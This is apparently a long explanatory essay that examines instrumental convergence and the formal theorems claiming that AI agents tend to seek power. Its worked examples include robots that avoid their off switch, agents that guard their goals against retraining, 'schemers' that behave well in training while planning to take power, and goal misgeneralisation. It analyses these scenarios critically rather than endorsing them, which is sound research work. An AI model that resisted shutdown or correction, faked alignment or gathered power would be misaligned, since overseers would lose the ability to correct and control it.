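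The largest change is in the last row. Carlsmith wrote that people too often leave instrumental convergence vague, and that his own 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of this. An AI may not seek power even if some part of its motivation favours it. In the 2024 post he imagined someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with his family. Taking over the world would let him check the paperclip endlessly, but would require a month away from home, so he stays home and accepts being slightly less sure about the paperclip.

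To compare the options, Carlsmith considers an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to fail. He doesn't assume that an agent literally calculates expected utility, but a formula shows how these factors interact. She should steal if

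$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > N$$

where $p$ is her chance of success, $A$ the value of the money, $I$ her aversion to what she must do to get it, $F$ how bad failure would be, and $N$ the value of staying honest. With $A = 100$, $I = 30$, $F = 60$ and $N = 40$, an even chance gives 35 − 30 = 5, and she keeps her job. She should steal only if her chance of success is above about 77%. If she minded stealing so much that $I$ was 80, even certain success would be worth only 20 to her, and she would never do it.

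This is Shulman's 2010 comparison, with a separate term added for inhibitions. It gives developers more options than the 2021 conditions did. They can make theft harder, teach the employee to dislike it, or pay her better, and no single measure has to work perfectly. Carlsmith thought alignment research had concentrated too much on the extremes, where either the machine can be trusted with any amount of power or the safeguards hold no matter what it wants.

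The framework also makes explicit an assumption in the older arguments. Bostrom and others often had in mind a machine that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is close to 1, so it can ignore the consequences of failure, and it can probably find a method that it has no inhibition against. In the example, $p$ becomes 1 and $I$ becomes 0, so the employee steals as long as the money is worth more to her than her present life. Carlsmith thought it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent machine would be in this position if progress were very fast, but far from obvious, because people could already use slightly weaker AI systems to guard against it. He considered it much less clear that going rogue would be rational for a machine without such an advantage.

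Carlsmith was more confident about agency and motivation, because companies want assistants that can plan and carry out a week of coding or run a business. Current agents already do a good deal of this in software. Public models are improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates a model by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. On METR's original plot this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The measure reflects a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone,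 according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but METR's typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each repair exposes new faults, which is hard to do without something close to planning. The models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. These results are much less informative about strategic awareness, since an agent can debug software for hours without using what it knows about computing power or being switched off. In early 2025 Carlsmith thought that existing agents met the planning conditions and cared about outcomes, at least in weak forms, but he found it harder to tell whether they considered going rogue or cared about outcomes far enough in the future. Asking an agent what it could do with more computing power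 wouldn't settle this, because it might answer perfectly and never use the answer in a plan.

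## What do the power-seeking theorems assume about the environment?

Carlsmith's conditions describe what an AI can do, understand and care about. Whether power is useful to it also depends on its environment. Some researchers have modelled this mathematically and proved that, in their models, most goals give an agent a reason to take resources or avoid shutdown. To do this, they had to state many premises that Omohundro and Bostrom had left unstated. But each theorem applies only to environments with a particular structure, and "most goals" has a technical meaning that people can easily mistake for a probability.

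### Regions the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to give Omohundro's argument a mathematical form. They model the universe as a set of regions, one of which might contain people. The agent has a pool of resources and decides at each step how to divide them among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Regions affect one another only through this shared pool.

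The agent adds up a separate utility for each region, judged by the region's final state:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later collect more. (Strictly, the definition requires every step to return what it uses, so panels qualify only if one step is long enough to include the payback.)

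Let $h$ be the region where people live, and let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from $h$. Suppose a cheap lunch in $h$ would supply everything needed for some plan $b$ in the other regions. Let $\Delta_h$ be the largest difference that the state of $h$ can make to the agent's utility, which is zero if the agent is indifferent. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from $h$ if

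$$U(b) > u + \Delta_h$$

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the *Bit Universe*. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may care more about some regions than others.

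Suppose the people's region contains four 1s and a second region contains four 0s. The agent starts with no energy, and each 1 in the second region is worth 1 to it. If it leaves the people's bits alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to flip the other two, and gets 2 from the second region. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can flip all four 0s and get 4. An agent that is indifferent to the people's bits therefore burns them all. If the agent values each of those bits at $w$, it gains 2 and loses $4w$ by burning them, so it burns them if $w$ is less than 0.5 and leaves them alone if $w$ is more.

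This argument depends mainly on the agent's indifference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is more useful for testing replies to him, such as the claim that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. In the model, plentiful energy in the asteroid belt gives the agent no reason to spare the Earth, because it can take both. It spares the Earth only if taking the Earth's resources would use more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider this implausible, since each square metre of land gets around 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

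Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, agrees that machines that care nothing for people would treat them badly, but finds this unsurprising. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. The argument about AI was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including some that care about people. He adds that designers would presumably choose the weights and could give the people's region a large one.

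A large weight on the region helps only if the agent values the same things there as the people do. Suppose the people like their bits in the pattern 1010. An agent that values 1s will flip or burn the 0s, and giving the region more weight won't stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected real conflicts of this kind because human preferences are complicated. They may be right, but as Thorstad points out, their theorems don't establish it.

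The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on. Nothing in a region can damage or switch off the agent unless the modeller adds a special rule, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, so the theorems have little to do with survival.

### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) assume nothing about resources and try to derive the value of power from the layout of the environment. They posted the first version in December 2019, soon after the debate over Russell's coffee robot, and presented a heavily revised version at a major machine learning conference in 2021. Rohin Shah, who had come up with the twitching robot example, was a co-author.

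Like Russell, they use a Markov decision process, with a finite number of states. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. The agent's total is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

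An optimal policy maximizes the expected total, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest expected total the agent can get starting from state $s$.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

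For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state always gets that state's reward, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it can also move to one other state and stay there, it can choose the better of the two rewards, which raises its power to 2/3. If it can visit the other state but has to come straight back, its power lies in between, at 7/12 for a very patient agent.

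This definition is close to Carlsmith's informal idea of power, but the power it assigns to a state depends on $D$. If $D$ makes it certain that the agent wants only to be off, being off has the most power. For a given $D$, the definition also ranks any two states by power, whereas Tarsney concludes from a more abstract model that an agent's options can't always be ranked this way.

A good policy doesn't always seek power in this sense. Suppose an agent can go north to a camp, where it can stay or walk on to a village, or north-east straight to the village. It can't stay in the village, but it can go on from there to an inn or a farm and stay at either. If rewards are random as before and the agent is very patient, the camp has a power of 3/4, because it gives access to three places to stay, and the village, which gives access to two, has a power of 2/3. But going north is best only if the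 camp has the highest reward of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. Otherwise, stopping at the camp just delays the agent. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers to show that seeking power can be a detour.

### What "most" means

Early versions of the theorems assumed that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution. In the 2021 version, Turner and colleagues replaced this strong assumption about goals with a way of counting. They consider every possible way to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states. A result holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of these reassignments fit the result as contradict it.

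They define the vote for probability distributions over rewards, which include single reward functions as a special case. Write $\text{Perm}(D)$ for all the reassigned versions of $D$. Then $f \geq_{\text{most}} g$ means that for every $D$,

$$\big|\{D' \in \text{Perm}(D): f(D') > g(D')\}\big| \;\geq\; \big|\{D' \in \text{Perm}(D): f(D') < g(D')\}\big|$$

A tied vote is enough, so "most" can mean exactly half.

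The theorems also require a definition of when one state offers more options than another. Let $F(s)$ be the set of futures an agent can choose from $s$. Each future lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. $F(s)$ *contains a copy* of $F(s')$ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future in $F(s')$ into a future in $F(s)$. For example, a room where the agent can stay in either of two chairs contains a copy of an otherwise identical room with only one chair.

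The first main result is that states with more options tend to have more power. If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then for every discount rate

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \text{POWER}_D(s',\gamma)$$

The other main result concerns what the agent does. Suppose the futures that follow action $a$ contain a copy of the futures that follow action $a'$, and the agent can reach the states they lead to only by choosing one of these actions now. Then for every discount rate

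$$P_D(s,a,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; P_D(s,a',\gamma)$$

where $P_D(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal in state $s$.

The proofs pair up reward functions. If a reward function makes the action with fewer options better, swapping which states receive which rewards gives another reward function that makes the action with more options better. Each reward function that favors fewer options has its own counterpart that favors more, so those favoring fewer can never outnumber those favoring more.

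### Shutdown in six orderings

Suppose a robot stands next to its own off switch. If it presses the switch, it goes into a state called *off* and stays there. Otherwise it walks into a hallway, and from there into a library or a workshop, where it stays for good. A very patient robot cares only about where it ends up, since it will spend nearly all its time there. We can assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three possible endings in six ways:

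| Off | Library | Workshop | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switches itself off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switches itself off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Goes to the library |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Goes to the workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Goes to the library |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Goes to the workshop |

The robot avoids shutdown in four of the six orderings. If the hallway led to 99 rooms, off would have the highest reward in only 1% of orderings. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player. Staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

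Patience matters here because the robot has to go through the hallway to reach either room. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, so that the next step counts as much as all later steps together, and the rewards for off, the hallway and the two rooms are 10, 9, 7 and 0 in some order. If off gets 9, the hallway 10 and the rooms 7 and 0, staying on is worth half of 10 plus half of 7, or 8.5. That is less than the 9 for switching off, so the robot switches off. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 14 favour switching off and 10 favour staying on. A very patient robot would stay on in 16 of them.

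In a simplified presentation of the model, Thorstad states the shutdown result for every discount rate, but the hallway example shows that this is too strong. A robot that shuts down is off forever at once, while one that stays on must spend a step in the hallway before it can stay in a room, so the futures that follow staying on don't contain an exact copy of being off.

### What the theorems take for granted

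| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in | The robot can't tell whether the workshop is locked |
| Rewards depend on states | The robot cares which buttons it pressed |
| The agent follows an optimal policy | The robot never works out that the hallway leads anywhere |
| For the shutdown result, the agent is patient enough | The robot cares mainly about its next step |
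| Shutdown is a single state with no way out | The robot still has things to choose between when it is "off" |
| One set of futures contains an exact copy of the other | A door that sometimes jams makes every future in one room slightly different |
| Every reassignment of rewards counts equally | Engineers choose the reward |

Turner and colleagues state nearly all of these themselves. They note that agents in most real tasks see only part of their environment and that training rarely produces optimal policies, though they expected their main conclusions to hold in those cases too. Their lottery example shows why optimality is a strong assumption. Some policy would have you buy next week's winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their definition counts such a policy toward an agent's power, whether or not the agent could find it. Later results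 cover agents that are not optimal.

The theorems also treat other people only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power, in their sense, takes it away from others. For example, an agent alone on an island could have a lot of power by their definition and gain more without harming anyone.

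### Goals about what the agent does

The assumption that rewards depend on states rules out Shah's twitching robot, whose reward depends only on its own movements. Turner later found that without this assumption, the power-seeking result can become much stronger or disappear.

Suppose a robot makes three button presses. The first either switches the robot off or leaves it on. After that it presses A or B twice. If the robot is on, the letter appears on a screen, and if it is off, the screen stays blank. (In the model, an agent goes on choosing actions after shutdown, but they have no effect.) How often staying on is best depends on what the robot's goal can distinguish:

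| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes if on | Outcomes if off | Share of orderings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is on the screen at the end | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Everything that appears on the screen | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Everything on the screen and every button press | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The gap grows with time. If the robot makes ten presses after the first instead of two, there are still only two possible final screens while the robot is on, but 1,024 possible sequences of screens. A goal about everything on the screen then favours staying on in 1,024 of every 1,025 orderings. A goal that also depends on button presses still favours staying on in exactly half, because the robot can still press the buttons in any sequence while it is off.

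Convergence in these models therefore comes from rewarding outcomes rather than actions. Ngo listed this assumption separately, as consequentialism, and here the result depends on it as much as on the environment. A modeller can remove the result while still defining reward on states, by including in each state a record of every button the robot has pressed. Being off is then no longer a single state, and the reward can distinguish all four ways of being off.

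### Dreamland

In his best-known objection to the shutdown result, Thorstad also changes what happens after shutdown. He replaces the off state with *Dreamland*, a set of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them.

Suppose Dreamland has three states, and we assign five different rewards, one to each of these states, one to the library and one to the workshop. The highest reward falls in Dreamland in 72 of the 120 possible assignments, so a patient robot will usually walk in and stay. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the robot could do elsewhere, the theorem favours entering it at every discount rate.

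Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one lot of sheep is much like counting another, and would value all the Dreamland states about equally. He has some sympathy with this answer, but defenders who give it must abandon the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

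Even if most agents would enter Dreamland, this implies less than Thorstad suggests. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee gives every Dreamland state a reward of zero, so it will ignore those states however many there are. Adding states changes how many possible goals favour Dreamland, but it doesn't change the goal of an existing robot. Engineers who could make their robot value Dreamland could presumably also make it value being off. Dreamland is therefore unlikely to work as a safety measure, but the example does show that the proportion of possible goals favouring an action can be a poor guide to what a real agent will do.

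The best reply accepts that the Dreamland states are much alike but explains why the library and the workshop differ. People mostly build machines to change something outside the machine. A working robot can cause many different results in the outside world, but all the Dreamland states look the same from outside. If goals depend only on outside results, Dreamland counts as one outcome, and a robot with the library and workshop available avoids it in four orderings out of six, just as it avoided being off. I find this a convincing defence of the conclusion, but it relies on a premise about goals that the theorem doesn't contain.

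### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad's other main objection is that counting permutations of an agent's rewards doesn't show what that agent will do. An agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being off and 2 or less to every other state will switch itself off. Most permutations of its rewards would make it stay on, but the agent maximises the rewards it has. If it is uncertain about its rewards, the probabilities it assigns to them already account for that uncertainty.

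The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the other reward functions. Thorstad doubts this, and gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 favour a crime. But his upbringing and capacity to learn made those 18 very unlikely, so it isn't a matter of luck that he helps her. He thinks a superintelligent agent with imperfect but reasonable training could similarly learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

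Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this, writing that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems also strengthen Russell's answer to LeCun and Zador, because they cover a large share of the possible goals in many environments, while his coffee robot had a single goal.

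Suppose engineers have a 90% chance of giving the robot by the switch a goal that lets them turn it off, and if they fail, it gets one of the six orderings at random. The chance that it avoids shutdown is then 0.1 × 4/6, or about 7%. With 99 rooms, it is 0.1 × 0.99, or about 10%. The 4/6 and the 0.99 come from the theorem. The theorem doesn't determine the 90%, which matters more, or whether the goals that result from failure are close to random.

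The rewards that engineers choose are probably not a random sample of the possible ones. Engineers reward things they can measure, such as points in a game or the position of a robot's hand, and shuffling those rewards among states would mostly produce bizarre goals that nobody would write down. Turner later studied rewards that depend on only a few features of a state. Suppose going left leads to a triangle and going right leads to a choice between a circle and a star. If the reward depends only on the shape, going right is best for two-thirds of the orderings of the three shapes, so the counting argument still works.

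The permutation argument fails if the reward depends on the agent's position. Suppose the reward is $ax + by$ at coordinates $(x, y)$, and going left leads to (−1, −1) while going right leads to (1, 1). The agent goes right if $a + b$ is positive and left if it is negative. Swapping $a$ and $b$ never changes the sum, so counting permutations gives no reason to expect one direction over the other, however many other rooms there are on the way. Predicting the agent's direction requires knowing which weights the engineers are likely to choose.

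## What must be assumed once agents are trained and not optimal?

When engineers train an agent on a reward, they get whatever policy the training process has reached by the time they stop, which may not maximise that reward. Turner and colleagues had used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, and expected later work to extend their theorems to learned policies. Ngo thought optimal policies were too unlike real agents to be a useful starting point. He told Turner in an online discussion that he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it well, would not take over the world. Turner answered that it made sense to solve the simpler problem first. He later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that not listening to him had been a serious error.

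Two papers then brought the theorems closer to trained agents. The earlier one replaces optimality with a condition on how an agent's choices change when someone changes its settings. The later one keeps optimality but applies it to the goal the agent has learned, which may differ from the one its engineers rewarded.

### Agents that choose badly

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, return to Pac-Man and simplify it to three endings. Either a ghost kills the player, or the player escapes and eats a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. This table shows how many of the six orderings make different agents more likely to meet the ghost, and how many make them more likely to eat fruit:

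| How the agent chooses an ending | Ghost more likely | Fruit more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the one with the highest utility | 2 | 4 |
| Takes the one with the lowest utility | 2 | 4 |
| Picks at random among those worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 (the other four are ties) |
| Picks at random among all three | 0 | 6 |
| Always takes the ghost | 6 | 0 |

Only the first agent is optimal, but the next three also favour fruit in more orderings than they favour the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli explain this with a property they call *retargetability*. Let $A$ be the set of endings with the ghost, $B$ the set with fruit, and $\theta$ the agent's settings, which here are its three utilities. Write $f(B \mid \theta)$ for the probability that an agent with those settings ends up in $B$. The agent is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever its settings favour $A$, there are $n$ ways to rearrange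 them that make it favour $B$ instead. The rearranged settings must all be ones the agent could have, and no two rearrangements may lead to the same settings. It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any starting settings,

$$\#\{\theta : f(B \mid \theta) > f(A \mid \theta)\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\theta : f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)\}$$

The proof works by counting orderings of the utilities. If the ghost, cherry and apple are worth 10, 5 and 0, the agent that picks the highest utility meets the ghost. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's gives 5, 10 and 0, and swapping it with the apple's gives 0, 5 and 10, so the agent eats fruit in both cases. The only other ordering in which it meets the ghost is 10, 0 and 5, which gives two more fruit orderings in the same way. Each ghost ordering therefore has two fruit orderings of its own, so $n$ is 2. The agent that always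 meets the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its utilities doesn't change what it does.

This condition is much weaker than optimality, so the theorem also covers agents without goals. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. It survives for the other five numbers, but not as a means to anything it wants. The theorem shows that a tendency to survive can be common among possible settings. To predict that an agent will look for clever ways to survive, one still has to assume that it plans.

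### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game set in a temple full of traps. At the start, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it immediately climbs down the ladder. If its reward depends only on its first move, four-fifths of the ways to order the rewards favour a different move, so the agent dies under most reward settings. If its reward depends on where it ends up, most settings favour climbing down, because the agent can reach many more places if it survives. So the theorem predicts survival only if changing the reward redirects the agent between outcomes, not just between actions.

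The same reasoning applies to leaving the first room. After 1,000 steps, many more screens are possible if the player has left the room than if it has stayed. If 5,000 screens were possible outside and 50 inside, $n$ would be 100, and an agent that picks the best final screen would stay in at most one of every 101 orderings.

Real learning algorithms have to discover the exit before a reward outside can influence them. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never leaves the first room whatever the treasures are worth, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. Turner and Tadepalli then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values sends it out to get the sword. They expect Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, to be more retargetable still. This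 is a partly informal analysis, not an experiment.

They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can teach an agent many different tasks. In 2022 they thought that training agents was safe only because the agents couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. METR's tests now include long software tasks, which suggests that this protection has weakened. But engineers can also use retargetability to train an agent to accept being switched off.

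Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that people will build dangerous agents. They also note that self-protection can be harmless, as when a mapping robot avoids being switched off because its owners want it to finish the map.

### A robot in a new building

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that an agent might have after training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent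 competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though the feedback in training was correct.

A hypothetical reception robot illustrates their theorem. Engineers train it to wait at the front desk of one building, then carry it to another, where it can press an off switch or go straight to one of three rooms and stay. Its training didn't cover the second building, so any goal that fits the training still fits it after we rearrange the rewards that goal assigns to the switch and the three rooms.

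In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the robot collects the reward for being off only once, but collects a room's reward at every step it stays there. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, staying in a room is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$$

times that room's reward. If the four rewards are 100, 3, 2 and 1, the robot switches itself off only when being off is worth 100, which is true in 6 of the 24 orderings. It stays on in the other 18. In general, with $n$ suitable places to stay, the robot avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals.

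A place is suitable if the robot can keep returning to it and the discounted visits add up to more than one. A room that takes 22 steps longer to reach than the switch doesn't qualify, because its discounted visits add up to only about 0.98. It would qualify if the robot discounted later visits less.

Krakovna and Kramar list most of their assumptions openly, and small changes to the example show how much some of them matter:

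- *The robot collects the reward for being off only once.* If the rewards are 8, 3, 2 and 1, it stays on in all 24 orderings, even when being off has the highest reward. In the 2021 model, where an agent that is off keeps collecting that reward, it would switch itself off in six of them.
- *No reward is negative.* If there is only one room, and the rewards are −1 and −2, the robot switches itself off whichever way round they are, because a room's penalty recurs at every step.
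- *The robot can't get back to any place it visited in training.* The proof also seems to need the opposite restriction, that it couldn't have reached the second building during training. Suppose the desk is worth 5 a step, being off 40 and a room 3. Swapping the last two makes the room worth 40 a step, and a robot with that goal would have left the desk if it could. The new goal therefore wouldn't fit how the robot behaved in training.
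- *Training picks evenly from the compatible goals.* The fraction $n/(n+1)$ is a probability only if this is true.

The robot must also learn a goal and then pursue it optimally. Thorstad observes that both follow-up papers are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as seeking power.

Krakovna and Kramar take the terms *probable* and *predictive* in their paper's title from Shah. Power-seeking is probable if it is likely to arise in trained agents, and predictive if it helps people foresee harmful behaviour in new situations. For example, if the paper's assumptions are true, we can predict that the reception robot probably won't press the switch, even though we can't tell which room it will choose. Whether power-seeking is probable depends on whether real training satisfies those assumptions. In an online exchange with Krakovna, Turner accepted that the result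 was predictive given its assumptions, but denied that it was probable. Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the compatible set was a strong assumption, and said that the paper was not meant to cover language models.

### What reward does during training

Turner's objection came from a change in his own views. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that researchers commonly misunderstand *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. In his view, they assume that a capable agent will end up wanting reward, or at least that the reward function describes its goal.

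One of the simplest methods of this kind, REINFORCE, updates a neural network like this:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,R\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\eta$ for the basic size of an adjustment and $R$ for the reward. The last factor is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. A reward of 2 changes $w$ twice as much as a reward of 1. Reward controls how strongly the agent learns from what it did, but the formula does not require the agent to represent reward or care about it.

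Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner argued, it has reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to care about the button and it would then collect less rubbish. Some algorithms are proven to eventually find the reward-maximising policy, but he argued that this doesn't change the conclusion, because the proofs require the agent to try every action. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

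This argument relies on instrumental convergence. The robot leaves the button alone to preserve its present goal, just as Omohundro's chess robot would. The essay includes a remark by the researcher Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want to control the button so nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Turner is therefore criticizing the assumption that the engineers' reward function is the agent's goal, and he leaves open the possibility that agents protect the goals they do have.

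Turner later added a note restricting the essay to methods like REINFORCE. The argument is less convincing for systems that search for actions with a high predicted score, as AlphaGo does, because part of such a system maximises something close to reward. He also thought that trained agents might care about reward to some extent, as some people do.

The criticism weakens the connection between his theorems and trained agents. Swapping the rewards of two rooms swaps the choices of an agent that maximises reward, but a trained network might acquire some other goal, or no clear goal. Turner and Tadepalli had called it speculation that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent.

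Turner (2024) was harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He was attacking the argument that training will probably produce *schemers*, AI systems that pretend to share people's aims while planning to gain power. Its defenders reason that many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave honestly, and that schemers would also earn high reward in training.

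Turner reproduced a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000, and researchers trained a network to add using only 992 of these pairs. The rules that give the right answer for those 992 and wrong answers for most others vastly outnumber the rules that add correctly. If we judged by the number of rules, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to add. So the number of rules that fit the training data is a poor guide to which one a network will learn.

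The essay is narrower than its title suggests. It covers language models that learn from large amounts of text and then receive light further training, but not systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. He also still thought his theorems were informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, if training produces such agents.

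### Which goals does training favour?

A maze experiment gives evidence against the assumption that training picks evenly from the compatible goals. Turner and others studied a network that controlled a mouse and earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go to the top right and looked for cheese more reliably once it was there, as Turner had predicted. Most compatible goals would not reliably lead the mouse to the cheese or the top right corner in a new maze. For example, a goal that rewards reaching the cheese in the training mazes and the bottom left square in all other mazes fits the training equally well. If training had picked evenly, this behaviour would have been very unlikely.

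Krakovna replied that the compatible set was never meant to predict such details, and that a system with these motives would probably still seek power in new situations. The second claim is plausible for a mouse that plans ahead, since it can't reach cheese or corners once it has been switched off. But this is Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which depends on what the mouse wants, not on how many other goals would have fitted its training.

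Researchers could test the assumption about shutdown in the same way, by training 100 reception robots from different random starting points, moving them to the second building and counting how many press the switch. If goals were random, with the rewards in the first example, about 25 would press it. If 90 did, training would have favoured goals that are rare according to the theorem. Ngo had suggested that this could happen if neural networks were much better at learning rules of conduct than at choosing actions for their consequences. Agents could then earn high reward without acquiring any convergent instrumental goals.

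*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason to expect the opposite. If an agent already has a far-reaching goal its designers didn't intend, and understands that they will penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training for as long as it expects those penalties. Its good behaviour earns reward, which strengthens the goal behind it. This explains how training could fail to remove a dangerous goal. But an honest agent that behaves identically earns the same reward, so the argument needs a further reason to expect the dangerous goal to appear first or to be easier to learn.

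Human feedback might supply such a reason. People often approve of an agent's position because they expect it to lead to something good. For example, a trainer might give a robot a high rating for getting the keys to a supply cupboard, because it can now restock the shelves. A system that learns rewards from these ratings could learn to reward having keys for its own sake, and the robot might then collect keys it never uses. Training would have made power a final goal, without the robot reasoning about what power is useful for.

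Thorstad describes a real agent that behaved somewhat like this. It learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become less likely as systems become more capable and learn from a broader range of situations. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it answered that this would be a poor strategy because the game gave points only for chests. This shows that a language model can understand the intended goal, but GPT-4o was only describing what it would do. Researchers discovered the game-playing agent's real goal only when they put it in a place with too many keys.

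## Does it follow from the usefulness of power that AI will pursue it?

It does not follow, because power can help with almost any goal and still not be worth pursuing. Getting it may conflict with something else the agent wants, or take more effort than it saves. Three philosophers examined this inference closely between 2024 and 2026. Gallow concluded that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. Tarsney thinks it contains an important truth that may not help us predict much. Thorstad thinks nobody has established a version strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. Much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney comes from their assumptions about what an agent's goals can be about.

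### From useful to pursued

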